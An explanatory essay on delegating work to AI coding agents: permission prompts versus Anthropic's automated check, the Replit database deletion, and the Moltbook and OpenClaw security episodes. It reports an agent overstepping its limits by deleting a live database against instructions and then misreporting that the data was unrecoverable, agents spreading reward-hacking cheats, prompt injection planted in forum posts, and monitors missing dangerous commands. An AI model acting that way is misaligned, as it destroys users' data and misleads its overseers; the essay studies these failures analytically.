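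Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its own product. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. The company had an interest in choosing commands that its own check would recognise and might not have publicised an embarrassing result, so the automated check may look better than it is. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% comes from far fewer independent tests than 1,053.

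The testers were not working on their own code, which probably made them less careful. They had little to lose and may not have known which files mattered. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that how closely people checked an agent depended partly on the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. A developer who could lose a month's work would presumably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time.

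Nothing harmful could run, which probably biases the result the same way. Like the volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway, testers may have guessed that nobody would let them cause a real disaster, and approving the command wasn't careless for anyone who believed that.

But the study may have made the testers look better than they would in ordinary work. People are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. Such mistakes are harder for the automated check to catch too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

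These biases could make the true gap much smaller, but they are unlikely to reverse it, because that would require developers working on their own code to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

People can do considerably better when a prompt is easier to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

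That is more than four times the testers' rate, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, so they had little time to grow tired, and more than a third of those prompts concerned unwanted actions. A developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one. Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and although nobody had asked for the call, many travellers would welcome it.

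Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting but supports its conclusion only weakly. Users chose their own mode, and people working on live systems, where mistakes do the most damage, may have been more likely to keep the prompts on. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

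### Do worried developers check more closely?

Developers who know about the dangers don't seem to read prompts more carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

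Of these developers, 68% were very or extremely concerned about an agent leaking secrets such as passwords, and 62% about unsafe commands. Developers who were more concerned were more likely to take some precautions with private data, such as removing sensitive details from their requests, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't establish that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because developers who let more actions through may also cause more incidents and so know of more. The answers are self-reports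 from volunteers, and the researchers call the findings exploratory.

Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence of people worrying about a danger and not guarding against it. It doesn't suggest that fear of takeover distracted them, because the dangers they worried about, leaked passwords and unsafe commands, are everyday ones. Some may feel they have little choice, since 69% in the same survey agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

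Confidence is another likely reason. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that caused visible failures, but they often missed hidden ones while remaining highly confident. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person described checking an AI system at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job.

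### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no changes without human approval, but it deleted the app's live database, as Fortune (2025) reports. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

According to SaaStr's own account, Lemkin's team had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But those warnings, like Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before acting, were only text for the agent to interpret, and nothing in the system enforced them. The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for both testing and real use, which the team hadn't realised.

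The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he believed it at first, but the data turned out to be recoverable. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide explained how to undo such changes, and doubts that a hastily built test project counted as "production", meaning a live system. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim. Steven Schwartz had made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real.

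The shared database explains how one bad command could do so much damage much better than the idea that the agent rebelled or panicked. Lemkin posted that Replit "goes rogue", which makes the deletion sound like a machine rebelling. The reports also repeat the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but an agent's description of its own behaviour can be as unreliable as its claim about the backup.

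Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and worked on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses a production database, while the editor uses a separate development one.

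Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it doesn't require anyone to notice a bad command. A permission prompt might have saved the data, but Lemkin's team had been building the app for nine days and, by SaaStr's count, for more than 100 hours. After that long, they could easily have approved the command.

### When a machine does the checking

Anthropic's experiment suggests that keeping the final decision does not always make people safer, although the popular complaint about delegation assumes it does. A developer who switches from prompts to auto mode delegates more, because an AI system now decides which actions can run, but fewer dangerous actions may get through. For the quarter of sessions that began without prompts, auto mode is more clearly an improvement, since almost any reasonable check is better than none.

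More delegation could still cancel out the benefit. Roughly:

harm = dangerous actions attempted × share the check misses × average damage

In the experiment, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check missed 11%. If missed commands did the same damage on average in both cases, an agent in auto mode could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before it did as much total harm as an agent with prompts. If developers working on their own code caught half of the dangerous commands, it could attempt about four and a half times as many.

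Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Much of that increase comes from not stopping to ask, so Claude isn't doing nine times as much work. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more batches of code changes. If dangerous actions rose by a similar amount, the automated check would still be much safer than permission prompts. But an agent left unwatched for hours might also do more damage before anyone notices, and the experiment didn't measure that.

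People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often. A person who watches for signs of trouble may be paying more attention than one who clicks "approve" every thirty seconds.

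One objection to auto mode is that a user who didn't trust the agent to run commands alone must now trust a second model to supervise it, and the same company makes both. If the two models have similar weaknesses, the second may miss the first one's mistakes. A flaw in the check could also affect every user at once. When the check misses a dangerous command, no prompt appears, and automation bias may keep the user from looking.

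This is a good reason not to treat the automated check as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify returning to the old prompts. People who approve nearly everything already trust the agent with hardly any check. An automated check is also easier to test, since researchers can run it on the same thousand commands after every update, and it doesn't get tired. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, though Anthropic arranged that test too. Willison agreed in August 2026 that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed to the 11% it missed and wanted more independent confirmation. He also planned to work on keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which is how Replit now protects its users' live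 databases.

People can still approve unsafe actions when an AI model flags suspicious ones and leaves the decision to them. Yan tested a version of this with 44 participants. The model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. The prompts didn't recommend a decision, though, so a clear warning might have worked better.

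Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such reviews may work better once the routine prompts are gone, because someone who sees two prompts a day has time to read both. But most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, which suggests that fewer prompts won't be enough unless each one also makes clear what the command would do.

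## Moltbook: talk of an AI uprising and an unprotected database

Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, the AI agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it can work across files, email, calendars and online accounts, for which users must give it their login details. It can also install "skills", add-ons that strangers may have written.

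In January 2026, when the agent was still called Moltbot, some owners had left their copies reachable from the internet. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly showed how an outsider could get into these copies and then reach whatever the owner had connected, including private Signal messages.

On 28 January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only. Users told their agents to join and typically gave them simple personalities (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). Every few hours, an agent visited, read other agents' posts and decided whether to write something. People could watch but were not supposed to post.

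### Religion, manifestos and the singularity

Strange posts appeared almost at once. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traces the first post about AI consciousness to the evening of 28 January. The next day an agent founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with the announcement "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." The first manifesto against humanity followed early on 30 January.

Elon Musk said the site marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calling it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". A "takeoff" is a period in which AI improves extremely fast. By 2 February, Pereira's *Moltbook* (2026) had described both comparisons with Skynet and jokes about agents "selling your human".

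The software alarmed other people more than the posts did. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called OpenClaw "basically a weaponized aerosol" because users were giving it full access to their passwords and databases. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he wrote this before Wiz, a cloud security company, published its findings. Karpathy changed his tone after trying such agents himself. He called the scene a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their computers. He had used an isolated machine and said that "even then I was scared".

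### What the database exposed

While people were arguing about what the posts meant, anyone on the internet could have rewritten them. O'Reilly discovered over the weekend of 31 January that Moltbook's database was open to the public, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* broke the story. Wiz found the same fault independently. Outsiders could read:

- about 1.5 million keys, each of which controlled one agent's Moltbook account
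- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts

A Moltbook key let its holder post as the agent but did not give access to the owner's computer. The OpenAI keys allowed wider misuse because they worked outside the site.

The database was exposed because Moltbook had no rules for which records a visitor could read or change. The site's web pages contained a key to the database, which is normal for the database service it used, but such a key is safe to publish only if the developer has also set those rules. On 30 January Schlicht had posted, as quoted by Dataconomy, "I didn't write one line of code for @moltbook", and said that AI had turned his design into reality.

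This was an ordinary harm from delegation and had little to do with what the agents were saying. The site worked, so Schlicht had no visible sign that the rules were missing. Programmers have made the same mistake without AI, but Wiz says it often finds exposed keys in applications that people build with AI. Wiz sells security services, but O'Reilly's discovery supports its account of Moltbook.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last security hole just over three hours later, at 01:00. After the first repair, outsiders could no longer read the keys but could still edit posts, which Wiz proved by changing a live one. Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours. When it returned on 3 February, it had cancelled all the old keys, so any copied keys were useless.

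The ability to edit posts mattered because Moltbook's readers were agents, many of them with access to their owners' files and passwords. A doctored post on an ordinary forum may misinform the people who read it, but on Moltbook it could be used for prompt injection, the attack Simon Willison warned about. An attacker could have hidden a command in a popular post and waited for agents to read it.

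Roytburg writes that "potentially millions of agents" could have acted on such a command. That is probably far too high, since Li's data for the first two weeks include posts or comments from only 55,932 accounts. Attackers also didn't need the database, because they could put malicious instructions in their own posts. Li cites researchers who found such instructions in 2.6% of the site's content. Editing existing posts would mainly have let an attacker use ones that already had a large audience, or write under a well-known agent's name. Wiz doesn't describe anyone doing this, and it is unclear how many agents would have followed the instructions.

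### Who was behind the posts?

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, an average of 88 agents each. But Gal Nagli, who led Wiz's investigation, told Huamani that he had his own agent register a million accounts. If those are among the 1.5 million, the remaining accounts average about 30 per owner.

Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of agents to people shows that the number of agents was inflated, but not who wrote the posts. Somebody with 88 agents is less likely to write all the agents' posts by hand than somebody with one.

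Li tried to find out from the timing. An agent that follows its schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post can do so at any moment. For each account, Li calculated:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that repeatedly leaves three one-hour gaps and then a 13-hour gap has the same average gap but scores above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting on its own and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. The rest were unclear.

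Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. None of these accounts was clearly acting on its own. The table shows five of the themes. The sixth, promotion of cryptocurrency, also began with an irregular account.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Prevalence before the shutdown | Prevalence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% |
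| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% |

Even at their peak, the manifestos made up fewer than one post in 200, so people who saw only the viral screenshots got a distorted picture of the site. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

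Li calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. An agent might post irregularly because its owner switches the computer off at night, and one that posts regularly might be following an order to write about revolution. Li also argues that the manifestos depended on people, because the manifestos nearly vanished after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. But every theme in the table declined, including talk of "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions to agents had suggested. People and agents may have moved on to other subjects.

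Li's two descriptions of the restart also conflict. In one, the irregular accounts returned first because a person had to reconnect each agent, while in the other, the regular accounts returned first because they didn't need anyone to reconnect them. The shutdown therefore supports the method less strongly than Li suggests.

People probably wrote or prompted much of the alarming text, but nobody can say what share. Even a post that an agent wrote unaided would be poor evidence of a plot. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that the models have learned from Reddit posts and science fiction stories about AI. An agent asked to post on a forum for AIs will naturally produce something that sounds like both.

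### Were people looking at the wrong danger?

The dates give little support to the popular complaint that talk of a make-believe uprising on Moltbook distracted the public from a real unprotected database. O'Reilly had warned about OpenClaw before he examined Moltbook, and Marcus had warned about it before Wiz reported anything. O'Reilly and Wiz both found the unprotected database within about four days of the site's opening. Wiz examined Moltbook as it was going viral, so the excitement about an uprising probably helped get the database fixed sooner.

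It also isn't clear that the people comparing Moltbook with Skynet had given OpenClaw their passwords. Some may only have been onlookers. The agents' owners had more reason to worry about security, and they could still read Marcus's warning despite the fake manifesto.

Some commentators took both dangers seriously. Stewart, who had exposed the fake screenshots, also told Huamani that agents that perform tasks on their own were "not science fiction", and that the industry was making progress towards extremely powerful ones. He was right to separate the two points, because fake posts on one website are weak evidence of what later agents will be able to do.

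Researchers do study how AI agents influence one another. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that activity on Moltbook followed many of the same statistical patterns as human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. But the agents barely held conversations. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the other did the same in return only about 1% of the time. One would expect agents that were conspiring to interact more than this, though perhaps not in public.

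Controlled experiments are more worrying. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, found that 94% of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, although one of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

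Both dangers also depend on the same delegation, in which an owner gives an agent passwords and lets it act on what it reads. Such an agent can do damage whether the text comes from a thief or from another agent. Limiting what the agent can reach better protects the owner against both.

### What happened to Moltbook and OpenClaw

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a Meta spokesperson looking forward to "innovative, secure agentic experiences". The site stayed busy after news coverage declined. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Lai, Woemmel and colleagues collected 13.5 million posts and comments from 181,585 agents up to 15 June. Over the weeks, individual agents repeated themselves more and became slightly more alike.

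OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, according to Mekanism's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network*. OpenClaw kept growing, and by August more than 370,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. Version 2.0, released at the end of that month, was easier to install. It also added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, as ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports. This matters because many people never change default settings.

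In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit that confirmed 24 flaws, none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers have fixed all those that needed action. Such fixes make it harder for outsiders to break in, but they don't reduce the agent's access to whatever its owner has connected. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still described the agent as both very useful and a major security challenge.

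### Did users give their agents less access?

It is unclear whether security warnings reduced the number of copies of OpenClaw that outsiders could find on the internet. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports a fall from 135,000 in February to 63,070 on 31 March and attributes some of it to the warnings, but the first figure comes from the company SecurityScorecard and the second from another, Censys. Censys' own count for 31 January, given in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, was 21,639, so by its figures the number had nearly tripled. Even that comparison is doubtful, because Censys had changed its search method in the meantime. A later paper, *ASTELD* (2026), cites reports of more than 500,000.

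These counts wouldn't settle the question even if they matched. CyberDesserts points out that hiding OpenClaw from the internet doesn't change what it is allowed to do. The agent can still read the same emails and use the same passwords, and a malicious message can still reach it through the inbox.

Users' posts about their agents are better evidence. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April, the months just after the Moltbook scare. Only 8.2% of the posts were mainly about what the agent could access. Users wrote much more about whether it worked, what it could do on its own and what it cost.

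Ma and colleagues read a sample of 40 posts about the agent's independence and found users giving it more access. One was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card". The sample is small, and people who write about independence are probably keener on it than most users. Those who had cut back their agent's access may have written about privacy or security instead, or stopped posting.

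Some users did think about limits. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected 543 safeguards that people had suggested on Reddit and GitHub, including giving the agent only the access it needs, running it in isolation and approving its actions. Approval is probably the weakest of the three because people readily click through prompts. The study argues that OpenClaw's developers should build such protections into the agent instead of leaving them as advice. The suggestions don't show whether anyone followed them, so a researcher would need to compare the same owners' settings before and after the scare to learn whether it changed their behaviour.
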